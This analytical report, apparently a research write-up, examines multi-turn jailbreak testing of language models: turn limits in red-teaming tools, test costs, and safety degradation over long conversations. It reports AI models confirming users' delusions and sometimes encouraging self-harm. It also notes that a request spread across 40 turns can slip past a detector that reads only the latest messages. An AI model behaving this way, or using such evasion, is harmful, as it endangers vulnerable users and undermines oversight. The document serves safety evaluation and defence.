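Cisco also publishes a leaderboard that gives each model a single score. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explained at its launch that the score is the average of a model's resistance to single-turn attacks and its resistance to multi-turn attacks, where resistance is 100% minus the ASR. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* recorded the standings in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 was first with 93.3. GPT-5.4 had 97.3 for single-turn resistance and 75.3 for multi-turn resistance. These two results match those in the May report after rounding, so the leaderboard doesn't independently confirm the study.

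GPT-5.4 averages 86.3, which falls in the leaderboard's "excellent" range even though about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 89.1. That score and Mini's multi-turn attack success rate of 12.18% imply a single-turn rate of about 9.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore did better than Mini against single-turn attacks but worse against multi-turn ones.

The weight given to each test can decide which model ranks higher overall. With equal weights, GPT-5.4 scores 86.3 and Nova 2 Lite scores 79.0, but Nova 2 Lite would rank higher if the multi-turn test counted for more than about 65% of the score. A company that runs a customer chatbot might reasonably give the multi-turn test that much weight, but it would need the separate single-turn and multi-turn rates to calculate the result.

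The newest models are harder to compare in this way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers several models released in November 2026. In its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attack attempt has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These headline figures combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they don't show which kind accounts for Astra's lower rate.

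## What turn limits do testing tools use, and why?

Most testing tools with a documented default stop a conversation after 5, 10, 15 or 30 turns. Their developers seldom explain the number, and when they do, they usually cite cost and running time. Only two tools have a stated reason based on how attacks behave as conversations get longer, and one reason supports a short limit while the other supports a long one.

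### Default limits

PyRIT has separate limits for each attack method. Its Crescendo attack gets ten turns and ten retries, according to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo*. RedTeamingAttack, a more general attack, also gets ten turns, according to Microsoft's class reference. Strands Evals, the testing part of the Strands Agents toolkit, has the same limits for Crescendo. It allows five turns for PAIR and five for GOAT, an attack in which a model chooses from a set of known techniques at each turn. LangWatch's harness, Scenario, allows 30 turns.

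Petri tests for a wider range of bad behaviour than harmful answers alone. A model called the auditor plays the user and invents the situation, and a judge model scores the finished transcript for flattery, dangerous actions and other qualities. Anthropic developed Petri and later announced that it had handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists Petri's default limit as 30 turns. Bloom, a related tool that measures one behaviour in depth, has a default limit of 15 turns, according to Meridian Labs' *Evaluation*.

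garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, allows five turns in its version of GOAT, which is inactive unless the user selects it. ARTKIT, a testing library described in BCG X's *Multi-Turn Personas*, also allows five.

The table lists only true defaults, from documentation available in December 2026. Most of that documentation has no version number, so the table marks older values where they are known.

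| Tool and method | Default turns | Retries and restarts | What ends a run early |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, Crescendo | 10 | 10 retries, on top of the turns | first success |
| PyRIT, RedTeamingAttack | 10 (formerly 5) | none listed | first success |
| Strands Evals, Crescendo | 10 | 10 retries | score of 0.7 out of 1 |
| Strands Evals, GOAT | 5 | none | score of 0.7 |
| Strands Evals, PAIR | 5 | none | score of 0.8 |
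| LangWatch Scenario | 30 | 10 retries, counted as turns | 9 out of 10 for two turns in a row |
| Petri | 30 (formerly 15) | both allowed, no separate cap listed | not stated |
| Petri Bloom | 15 | off | not stated (original Bloom: first success) |
| garak, GOAT | 5 | none listed | first success |
| ARTKIT | 5 | none listed | attacker's own claim of success |

Two of these defaults have doubled. An older Microsoft PyRIT class for general red-teaming allowed five turns, and its apparent successor allows ten. Petri's *Solver* had a limit of 15 turns before Petri moved to Meridian Labs, and the default is now 30. Someone who reports a result "with Petri's default settings" could mean either limit, depending on when they installed it. PyRIT's Crescendo limits are still ten turns and ten retries, as they were in the older Microsoft class.

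### Values that only look like defaults

Documentation also contains sample commands, which often set a turn limit different from the default. A user who copies one gets that limit instead.

| Tool | Default turns | Turns in examples |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, Crescendo | 10 | 2 and 7 |
| Petri, earlier version | 15 | 15 to 40 |
| Petri Bloom | 15 | 15 and 30 |
| LangWatch Scenario | 30 | 50 |
| Promptfoo, Crescendo | not stated | 5 and 10 |
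| Promptfoo, GOAT | not stated | 5 and 8 |
| Azure's cloud red-teaming agent | not stated | 5 |

Promptfoo's main example gives Crescendo, GOAT and a simulated "mischievous user" five turns each, and gives two other attacks, Hydra and Goblin, ten each. Comments in the example label two other Crescendo settings as defaults, but not the turn limit, so five may not be the default. A later example on the same page, about continuing after a success, gives Crescendo ten turns and GOAT eight.

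Every sample command in Petri's old tutorial set the turn limit to 40, more than twice the default at the time. Many early users probably ran 40-turn audits without deliberately choosing that limit.

### What a turn limit counts in each tool

LangWatch's default limit of 30 turns is three times PyRIT's ten, but its maximum number of calls to the target is only one and a half times as large. PyRIT doesn't count its first ten retries as turns, so a run can call the target 20 times and still keep ten turns in the conversation. After the tenth retry, PyRIT leaves refusals in the conversation and counts them as turns. LangWatch's harness counts deleted exchanges towards the limit, so a run can make at most 30 calls, and as few as 20 of them may remain in the conversation.

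PyRIT can also start from a prepared conversation, whose turns count toward the limit. Its function for generating these openings writes three turns by default, which would leave seven of the ten turns for the live target. A stand-in model writes the replies in the opening, so those three turns would not test whether the target refuses.

The turn budget for PAIR depends on the implementation. Strands Evals keeps all five PAIR attempts in one conversation, so the budget is 5 turns and a target with memory retains every failed attempt. In the tests by He and colleagues, the budget is 1 turn.

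Petri's limit applies to the auditor's turns. The auditor may use a turn to return an invented tool result or roll the conversation back, so 30 auditor turns may include fewer than 30 user messages. The option list in *Running Audits* describes the setting as auditor turns, but Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* describes the same audit-wide setting as conversation turns.

Early-stopping rules can also distort results. Strands Evals ends a GOAT conversation when a reply scores 0.7, but a separate evaluator later decides whether the target failed, using a default threshold of 0.3. A conversation could therefore cross the failure threshold at turn two but continue to turn five, so its length would overstate how many turns it took to make the target fail. In an optional mode, garak runs several copies of a conversation side by side and waits for all of them to finish. If only one copy succeeds at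 an early turn, that success never reaches the final judge.

### Ceilings and settings that do nothing

Strands Evals is the only one of these tools with a documented limit that overrides the user's setting. It stops every attack at 50 turns, and if a user asks for more, it lowers the number without a warning. A tester who sets 100 turns and reports ASR(100) would actually be reporting ASR(50). According to Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, 50 is also the default for people who write their own attack task and don't choose a number of turns.

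In LangWatch's harness, scripted red-team tests ignore the general `max_turns` setting and use `total_turns` instead. A user who sets `max_turns` to 10, expecting a short test, gets the default of 30 turns.

Both mistakes are easy to catch in the transcripts. For example, if a test was supposed to allow 100 turns but every failed conversation ended at exactly 50, the actual limit was 50.

### Tests that allow one turn

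Some widely used tests allow the attacker a single message. HarmBench's standard attacks may revise that message many times before the harness scores it, but the target receives no earlier conversation. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, also used single prompts and single replies when it launched in December 2024.

If the prompts in a single-turn test are fixed in advance, every model receives the same words, so a difference between two models can't come from an attacker that happened to do better against one of them. Other laboratories can also repeat the test exactly. The judge reads only one reply, so testers don't need a rule for scoring a harmful answer followed by a refusal. However, the test gives no information about what happens on the second turn.

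Tests that use the same benchmark can have different turn limits, because testers can take the benchmark's goals without adopting the rest of it. Zhang and colleagues allowed five turns for each HarmBench goal, while the Scale AI study set no turn limit.

Azure's red-teaming agent, which Microsoft built on PyRIT, is harder to classify. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* includes a note that the agent supports only single-turn interactions, but it also lists Crescendo and Multiturn as attack strategies, with no turn limit for either. If the user chooses no strategy, the agent sends only direct requests, ten for each of four kinds of harm. Microsoft (2025) described the agent at its launch in April 2025 in terms of single-turn success, so the note may be out of date. In an example for the cloud version of the agent, Microsoft sets the number of turns to five.

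The agent's sample results file records the types of harm and the attack techniques, but not the number of turns. It also groups success rates by attack difficulty, and Microsoft rates both multi-turn strategies "difficult", along with some attacks that disguise a single message in two steps. The success rate for "difficult" attacks could therefore mix single-turn and multi-turn results.

Prisma AIRS, a commercial security product, runs only one-turn attacks by default, and customers have to turn on multi-turn attacks themselves, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations*.

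### The reasons developers give

The reasons given most often for limiting turns are cost and time. Promptfoo warns that more turns make an attack more aggressive but also slower and more expensive, and recommends running multi-turn attacks on fewer test cases. Meridian Labs names the turn limit as one of the two main settings that control Petri's cost. A full default run has more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, which takes a few hours and a "non-trivial API spend", according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* uses two-turn limits so that its examples run quickly.

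These are good reasons to have a limit, but they don't justify any particular number. The same is true of the advice in *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, the framework Petri runs on. It recommends limiting time, messages, turns, tokens or cost because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of completing.

The Petri documentation discusses context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Petri's judge reads the whole transcript, including every branch the auditor abandoned, so Meridian Labs advises choosing a judge whose context length exceeds what the turn limit alone would require. Petri also compresses the auditor's history by default when it nears the auditor's context limit. Context length hardly constrains ordinary chat today. Twenty turns of 500 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of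 one) total 10,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept. Agents that read files and web pages can use up the available context much faster.

GOAT in Strands Evals is the only case where a documented plateau supports the turn limit. Strands Agents explains the five-turn default by citing the original GOAT paper, which found diminishing returns after a handful of turns. That is a sensible basis for a default, but the evidence covers only one attack and dates from 2024. Gains from later turns can also be large even as they diminish, as the late successes in Ozmen and Majumdar's tests showed for a different attacker.

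LangWatch recommends a longer limit of 50 turns. It says agents that hold at the first turn "often break by turn 20", and that shorter tests miss weaknesses that appear only under sustained pressure. It gives no figures for this. LangWatch's attacker spends the first fifth of its turns building rapport and deliberately hides its aim. Nearly any target would hold at turn one of such an attack, so the comparison with the first turn is weak evidence. If most failures did come by turn 20, that would support a limit somewhat above 20, but it would not explain the other 30 turns.

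To save time, LangWatch suggests turning off the scoring after each turn instead of lowering the turn limit. Without scores, the attacker no longer adapts to each reply. The sample code for quick runs also turns off the refusal detection that triggers retries. LangWatch's quick test and full nightly test both have a budget of 50 turns, but the nightly test gives the attacker far more feedback.

The documentation gives no reason for most of the remaining defaults, including PyRIT's ten turns and ten retries, Petri's 30 turns, Bloom's 15 and garak's five.

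Some of these values may have spread by copying. Strands Evals and the older PyRIT class for Crescendo both use ten turns, ten retries and a success threshold of 0.7, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Strands Agents cites the original Crescendo paper, so both tools could have taken numbers from there, or one could have copied the other. Copying makes results easier to compare, provided the tools also count turns the same way.

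Research papers use a similar range, mostly five to ten turns, though Shen and colleagues allowed 15. Petri and LangWatch's harness both default to 30 turns. Most published turn-by-turn curves end well before that, so they can't be used to judge whether a limit of 30 is justified or wasteful.

### What it costs to go from 5 turns to 20

Suppose a tester has 500 goals and raises the turn budget from 5 to 20. At each turn the harness calls the attacker, the target and the judge once. To keep the sum simple, assume there are no retries and no attack succeeds, so every conversation runs to the limit. The number of calls then rises from 7,500 to 30,000, exactly four times as many. (PyRIT's Crescendo checks for a refusal separately before it scores the reply, which adds a fourth call to most turns.)

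The amount of text grows faster than the number of calls, because the harness resends the whole conversation each time. At turn 1 the target reads one message. At turn 20 it reads 20 messages and 19 of its own earlier replies. If a message has m tokens and a reply has r, the target's total input over a conversation of T turns is

input = m × T(T + 1)/2 + r × T(T − 1)/2.

For large T this is roughly (m + r) × T²/2, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the input.

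If each message is 100 tokens and each reply is 400, the target's input per conversation is 5,500 tokens for five turns and 97,000 for twenty. This example also assumes that the attacker's input is the full conversation plus 1,000 tokens of instructions, and that the judge's input is only the newest reply plus 500 tokens of instructions, with a verdict of 100 tokens. These assumptions give the following totals for all 500 goals.

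| Quantity | 5 turns | 20 turns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to each of the three models | 2,500 | 10,000 | 4 times |
| Attacker's input tokens | 5.0 million | 57.5 million | 11.5 times |
| Target's input tokens | 2.75 million | 48.5 million | 17.6 times |
| Judge's input tokens | 2.25 million | 9.0 million | 4 times |
| All input tokens | 10.0 million | 115.0 million | 11.5 times |
| All output tokens | 1.5 million | 6.0 million | 4 times |

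The judge's input grows only fourfold because it doesn't include the conversation history. If the judge read the whole conversation after every turn, its input would rise from 5 million to 57.5 million tokens, the same as the attacker's. Petri avoids this by having the judge read the transcript once, at the end, but then the harness can't use the judge's verdict to stop a conversation early.

At a hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for all three models, the five-turn test costs $35 and the twenty-turn test $290. The longer test costs about eight times as much, but $290 is still a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Cost becomes a better reason for a short limit when the tester runs many combinations. Testing fifteen targets with each of five attack methods would bring the two totals to about $2,600 and $21,800, before any repeated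 runs. Models that reason at length before answering would cost more. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which would make resending the conversation history cheaper.

In a one-turn benchmark with 500 fixed prompts of 100 tokens each, the target's input totals 50,000 tokens, about a thousandth of its input in the twenty-turn test. The tester also doesn't need an attacker model.

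Early stopping reduces the number of calls a longer test needs, by an amount that depends on the target. With the success rates that Ozmen and Majumdar measured, an average conversation would use about 3.7 turns under a budget of five and at most 8.4 under a budget of 20, so the number of calls would rise by a factor of at most 2.3, instead of 4. If no attack succeeds, every conversation uses the full budget, so the safest models take the most calls to test.

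Running time depends mostly on how many conversations the tester can run at once. In Microsoft's two-turn examples from June 2026, a RedTeamingAttack run took 16 seconds and a Crescendo run took 55, or about 8 and 27 seconds per turn. At those speeds, and with PyRIT's default of one attack at a time, 500 goals would take 6 to 19 hours with five turns each and 22 to 76 hours with twenty. Running 20 conversations in parallel would cut the twenty-turn test to between one and four hours, if the provider's rate limits allowed it. The turns within a conversation still have to happen in order, because the attacker needs each reply before it can write the next message.

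## What happens in conversations longer than the tests?

Most real conversations with chatbots last fewer than ten turns, so a typical test is long enough to cover them. A small share run to hundreds of turns, but the longest default among testing tools is 30. The few experiments on longer conversations found that some models become less safe as a conversation goes on, while others stay stable or grow more cautious. A ten-turn result usually doesn't predict which way a model will go.

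### How long real conversations are

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives the median number of turns in two collections of real chats. ShareChat contains conversations that users made public through share links, and its median was three turns for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one for Perplexity. WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep the text, and its median was two.

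The means are much higher than the medians, at 11.2 turns for Gemini in ShareChat. Half of those conversations had three turns or fewer, so the longer half must average at least 19 turns and contain more than 85% of all the turns. People may be more likely to share unusually long conversations, though, and WildChat's mean was only 3.3 turns.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports conversation lengths for one kind of product, customer-service agents. In 4,000 real conversations, the median was three turns and the 95th percentile was ten. Conversations with the simulated customers used to test the same agents were limited to eight turns, and a quarter of them reached that limit. At least one in twenty real conversations was therefore longer than any simulated one.

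For general chat, *MemBubble* (2026) found that about 95% of 1,000 samples from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, had at most 34 messages, or about 17 turns. Long conversations are probably less common than this suggests, because the WildChat samples had a median of about 3,500 tokens, whereas *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found that nearly 60% of all WildChat conversations have fewer than 1,000 tokens.

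Some people have far longer conversations with chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The median conversation was 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the mean was about 41 turns and the longest was about 2,500. Eighteen of the 19 users had at least one conversation of more than 200 turns.

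| Conversations | Median turns | Mean turns | 95th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareChat, ChatGPT | 3 | 7.5 | – | – |
| ShareChat, Gemini | 3 | 11.2 | – | – |
| ShareChat, Grok | 3 | 6.2 | – | – |
| ShareChat, Perplexity | 1 | 1.6 | – | – |
| WildChat | 2 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Customer service | 3 | – | 10 | – |
| Selected WildChat and LMSYS chats | – | – | about 17 | – |
| 19 users who reported harm | about 7 | about 41 | – | about 2,500 |

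The last row comes from a small group of people who volunteered because something had gone wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how common such conversations are. It does show that a ten-turn test can cover a harmed user's median conversation and still miss nearly all of their longest ones.

### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The statement doesn't give a number of turns or a failure rate.

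Later that year, The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that, in internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the length of the conversations or the starting rates. If the 50% is relative, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

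The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in harm-to-others cases.

Problems have also occurred when agents run for a long time. OpenAI has reported that its existing evaluations missed unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work on its own for very long periods.

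### Fifty turns with a persistent attacker

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran one of the longest controlled tests. They gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer. The longest conversations had 101 messages (a "depth" of 101 in the paper), including 51 replies from the model being tested.

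Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply. The table gives the share that it labelled unsafe.

| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 10% | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 0% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 0% | 57% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 0% | 39% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 15% | 62% | 85% |
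| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 0% | 48% | 64% |

Each rate is for a single reply, whereas ASR(T) is cumulative. The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so a target could go back to giving safe ones. On average, though, the share of unsafe replies rose by 47 percentage points over the first five added turns and by another 19 over the next 45. As in the shorter tests, most of the increase came early.

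The test covered only two requests and three fairly small models, and a single classifier judged all the replies. Salmani and Lewis present the results as evidence that late deterioration can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### Harm without an attacker

The user in that test wanted a harmful answer, but in other long conversations nobody is trying to break the model's rules. A distressed person may describe a false belief and the model may agree with it, or the person may mention suicide and the model may fail to suggest help. An attack success rate doesn't apply here because no attacker has a goal to compare the reply with. Refusing to talk may not be the right response.

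Moore, Anthis and colleagues found 69 messages in their logs in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, now an old model. How long a conversation lasts may depend partly on what the chatbot writes. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

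Simulated users allow a more controlled comparison. For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) generated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each with six models. The simulated users became more distressed as the conversation went on and mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others only in the last four turns. Their distress was the same in both halves of the comparison, but in one half they also held a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was sentient.

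With delusional users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. The delusion made some models less likely to offer help. OLMo-3-7B suggested outside support at least once during the last four turns in 66% of conversations where the user was distressed but not delusional, and in 22% where the user was both.

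By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested support in 67% of conversations at the first sign of mild distress and in nearly all of them by the eighth turn. GPT-5.5 also suggested help more often to delusional users than to the others.

For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent each of 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day. The messages came from a fictional user who slowly develops psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Four raters recorded when each model began to treat the user's experiences as a possible mental-health problem.

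| First clinical response | Models |
|---|---|
| Messages 3 to 7 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Instant |
| Message 14 | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| Messages 21 to 26 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The three Claude 4.5 models kept up their clinical response for most of the 30 days, though Sterna and colleagues criticise Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as ill too soon. Claude Opus 3 alternated between clinical and non-clinical responses. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually responded in clinical terms but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot.

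Each model had only one conversation, and the messages grew more alarming every day. A model that became more cautious at message 21 may have been reacting to that message rather than to the 20 before it. Aquilina and colleagues' design has the same problem, because distress rises with the turn number.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two by varying only how much history the model received. The researchers took stretches of up to 20 messages from the real logs of 18 users and had newer models write their own replies to each user message. Then they added earlier parts of the same conversation. With 350 earlier messages added (about 175 turns), GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

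That comparison is limited because the self-harm cases came from only six users, and the longer version could include only stretches with 350 earlier messages available. The two rates may therefore come from partly different conversations, and the longest conversations may also have been the most difficult.

### Why safeguards might fail late

Early instructions may lose influence as a conversation gets longer. A developer's instructions usually come at the beginning of the text the model receives, and after 100 turns they are a tiny part of it. Aquilina and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave the four open models either a fixed safety instruction or, before every reply, new guidance from a separate check for delusional beliefs. Only the repeated guidance clearly reduced how often the models confirmed delusions. But it also contained an assessment of that particular user,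 so its content may have mattered more than how recently the model had received it. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a similar result with simulated users, whose delusional language increased less when the model's replies took account of a running score.

Models may also stay consistent with their earlier replies. After agreeing with a false belief ten times, a model has ten examples of its own agreement in the conversation. Aquilina and colleagues found that conversations involving delusions contained fewer suggestions of help when the model accepted the user's premises for more turns in a row (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations involving only distress, the correlation was +0.26. The researchers call the accumulated agreement "narrative debt", but a correlation can't show that it caused the failures.

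Salmani and Lewis found that the target's replies kept getting worse even as the simulated attacker's messages became less openly harmful. This fits the explanation above, since the replies should have improved if only the latest message mattered. It isn't conclusive, however, because a harmless-looking message can still refer back to a harmful request.

Consistency could also explain why some models stay safe. A model that has been cautious from the start has its own cautious replies in the conversation history, which would fit the steadiness of the Claude 4.5 models. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a conversation in which the model stayed firm and kept directing the user to seek help as the delusion grew.

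The model's tendency to repeat its earlier behaviour is unlikely to fully explain the effect of conversation length. Moore, Mock and colleagues allowed for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, and estimated that every additional 100 messages still raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about four points and lowered its rate of discouraging harm by about four. Its rates of flattery and active help with harm didn't clearly change.

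A long chat may not fit in the model's context, so the software has to drop or summarise the older parts. An ordinary 100-turn chat would still fit, but at 500 tokens per turn the 2,500-turn conversation would exceed a million tokens. None of these experiments measured what happens when the beginning is dropped, but summarising also has risks. When Aquilina and colleagues had the open models summarise the conversation before each reply, the odds that they suggested help fell by about 39%, possibly because the summaries repeated the delusion.

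Memory across conversations can carry a problem into a new chat, but it can also carry a warning, which OpenAI tries to do with its safety summaries. Users can also recreate memory by hand. One person in the logs repeatedly pasted the same text into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality. Moore, Mock and colleagues tested models without memory features, and they suggest this may be one reason GPT-4o behaved better in their replay than in the original chats. But they had chosen those chats because the original replies were harmful, so a rerun would probably have looked better anyway.

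### A safeguard's own window

Many products have a separate safeguard, often a smaller model that reads the conversation and flags problems. The safeguard has its own limit on how much it can read, which may be far lower than the chatbot's.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads only the latest 24 messages, which the paper calls "turns", or about 12 exchanges. If a user states a harmful purpose in the 5th exchange, the detector no longer reads that message by the 17th. At the 100th exchange, it reads about an eighth of the conversation.

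The effect depends on when the detector runs. If it checks the conversation after every message, it can still catch an attack at turn 90 if the evidence fits into 12 exchanges. An attacker who spreads a request over 40 turns never has to expose all of it to the detector at once. If the detector runs only once, at the end of a 100-turn conversation, it misses anything in the first 88 turns.

The detector also cuts every message to 256 tokens. Chatbot replies in *ThoughtTrace* averaged between about 480 and 810 tokens, depending on the turn, so the detector would miss roughly half to two thirds of a typical reply.

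On a benchmark of 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 2.8% of safe conversations. The longest conversation had 102 messages, but the median had eight. These rates therefore come mostly from conversations that fit inside the window, and they are weak evidence of how well the detector works at turn 100.

Giving a detector more of the conversation doesn't guarantee better detection. Hu, Salih and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B as a detector. It caught 36.2% of jailbreaks when it read the last four messages and 37.0% when it examined the whole conversation in three ways and took a majority vote. The comparison is rough because the two versions had different instructions, but the detector missed most jailbreaks even when it had the whole conversation.

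Judges may also see only part of a conversation. In *Lost in Delusion*, the judge read each reply with at most three earlier turns. That is enough to recognise agreement with a delusion, but perhaps not a gradual change over 16 turns.

### From turn 10 to turn 100

Suppose a test counts a conversation as harmful if any reply is harmful. With the same attacker and the same kind of conversation, the harm rate at turn 10 is then a minimum for the rate at turn 100, but a poor estimate of it. If Salmani and Lewis had stopped at the sixth reply, they would have found that 51% of replies were unsafe on average. A forecast for the 51st reply would have been 51% if it assumed no further change, and nearly 100% if it assumed that the share of safe replies kept halving every five turns. The actual figure was 70%, which could not have been predicted from the first six replies.

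When harm arises without an attacker, the important part of the conversation may come after turn 10. In Aquilina and colleagues' test, users first mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others at turn 13, so a ten-turn version would have contained no such message. In the 30-message script, 11 of the 15 models had not given a clinical response by message 10. Seven of them gave one later and four never did, but a tester who stopped at message 10 could not have told these two groups apart.

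A bad result in a short test is therefore more conclusive than a good one. If a model confirms delusions in half of its replies within ten turns, we don't need a longer test to know it has a problem, whereas a pass only shows that it does well for ten turns. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 held up well for 16 turns, which is encouraging, but GPT-5.4's results with much longer histories are a reason not to assume that they would hold up for 100. None of these experiments includes the frontier models of late 2026.

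Replaying long histories is a practical way to test conversations of that length, because the target writes only the replies that the tester wants to score. Moore, Mock and colleagues made 28 runs with GPT-5.4 for about $1,850, including the judge. But another model wrote the earlier replies, and the conversation might never have gone that far if the target had written them. A tester could replay histories to find where a model is likely to fail, then run a smaller number of full-length conversations to check whether the model reaches those points by itself.

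## How can one test report results for many turn budgets?

A test that records the turn of the first success on each goal can report the attack success rate (ASR) for every turn budget up to its own limit. For example, a tester who has run ten-turn conversations can estimate ASR(3) without a separate three-turn test, provided that the first three turns go the same way as they would in a three-turn conversation. They may not, most obviously when the attacker is told how many turns it has.

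The calculation comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Here the event is the first success, and time is measured in turns.

### From hazards to a success rate

Write S(t) for survival, the chance of no success by the end of turn t, and h(t) for the hazard, the chance of a first success at turn t if none has come before. A conversation survives turn t only if it survived the turn before and then had no success at turn t, so

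S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h(t)).

Every conversation starts without a success, so S(0) = 1. Applying the formula once for each turn up to T turns S(T) into a product, and the ASR is whatever has not survived:

ASR(T) = 1 − ∏ (1 − h(t)), with the product running over t = 1, …, T.

The tester estimates h(t) by dividing the number of first successes at turn t by the number of conversations "at risk", meaning those that reach turn t without an earlier success. Suppose 100 conversations have 10, 18, 12 and 6 first successes at turns one to four.

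| Turn | At risk | First successes | Hazard | Survival | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 72 | 12 | 16.7% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 54% | 46% |

Adding up the successes would give the same ASR column, but the hazards add information about timing. The attack had a third as many successes at turn four as at turn two, but its hazard only halved, because fewer conversations remained. In conversations that reached turn four, the attack was exactly as likely to succeed on that turn as it was at turn one of a new conversation.

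The same table can be used to calculate the chance that a larger budget would produce a success against a target that has resisted so far. After t turns without a success, the chance of one in the next k turns is 1 − S(t + k)/S(t). For a target that has resisted for two turns, the chance of a success at turn three or four is 1 − 0.54/0.72, or 25%.

### Conversations that end early

The other 54 conversations are censored, which means that observation ended before any success. We know the attack had not succeeded by turn four, but not whether it would have succeeded at turn five. If every censored conversation runs to the turn limit, as all the failures did in the eight-turn tests by Ozmen and Majumdar, the product formula gives the same result as a simple count.

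The formula becomes useful when some conversations end early, for example because the provider's service fails. Suppose 20 conversations end after turn one and 8 more after turn two, all without a success, and the hazards are the same as before.

| Turn | At risk | First successes | Break off afterwards | Hazard | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 8 | 20% | 28% |
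| 3 | 48 | 8 | 0 | 16.7% | 40% |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 10% | 46% |

This calculation is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Each conversation counts in the denominator only while it runs. The estimate for four turns is still 46%, although the tester saw only 36 successes.

Two simpler methods give the wrong success rate. Dividing the 36 successes by all 100 conversations gives 36%, which is too low because it counts the 28 lost conversations as if the target had resisted for all four turns. Leaving out the lost conversations gives 36 out of 72, or 50%, which is too high. A conversation that has already succeeded can't break off later, so this method removes only conversations without a success.

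The lost data does make the estimate less certain. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for this purpose, gives the standard error as

SE = S(T) × √( Σ d_t / (n_t × (n_t − d_t)) ),

where n_t is the number at risk at turn t and d_t the number of first successes. The standard error is 5.0 percentage points for the complete data and 5.8 after the losses. A tester who publishes the numbers at risk, succeeding and breaking off at each turn lets readers calculate the ASR and its uncertainty for any budget up to the limit.

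### A discovery curve that counts strategies

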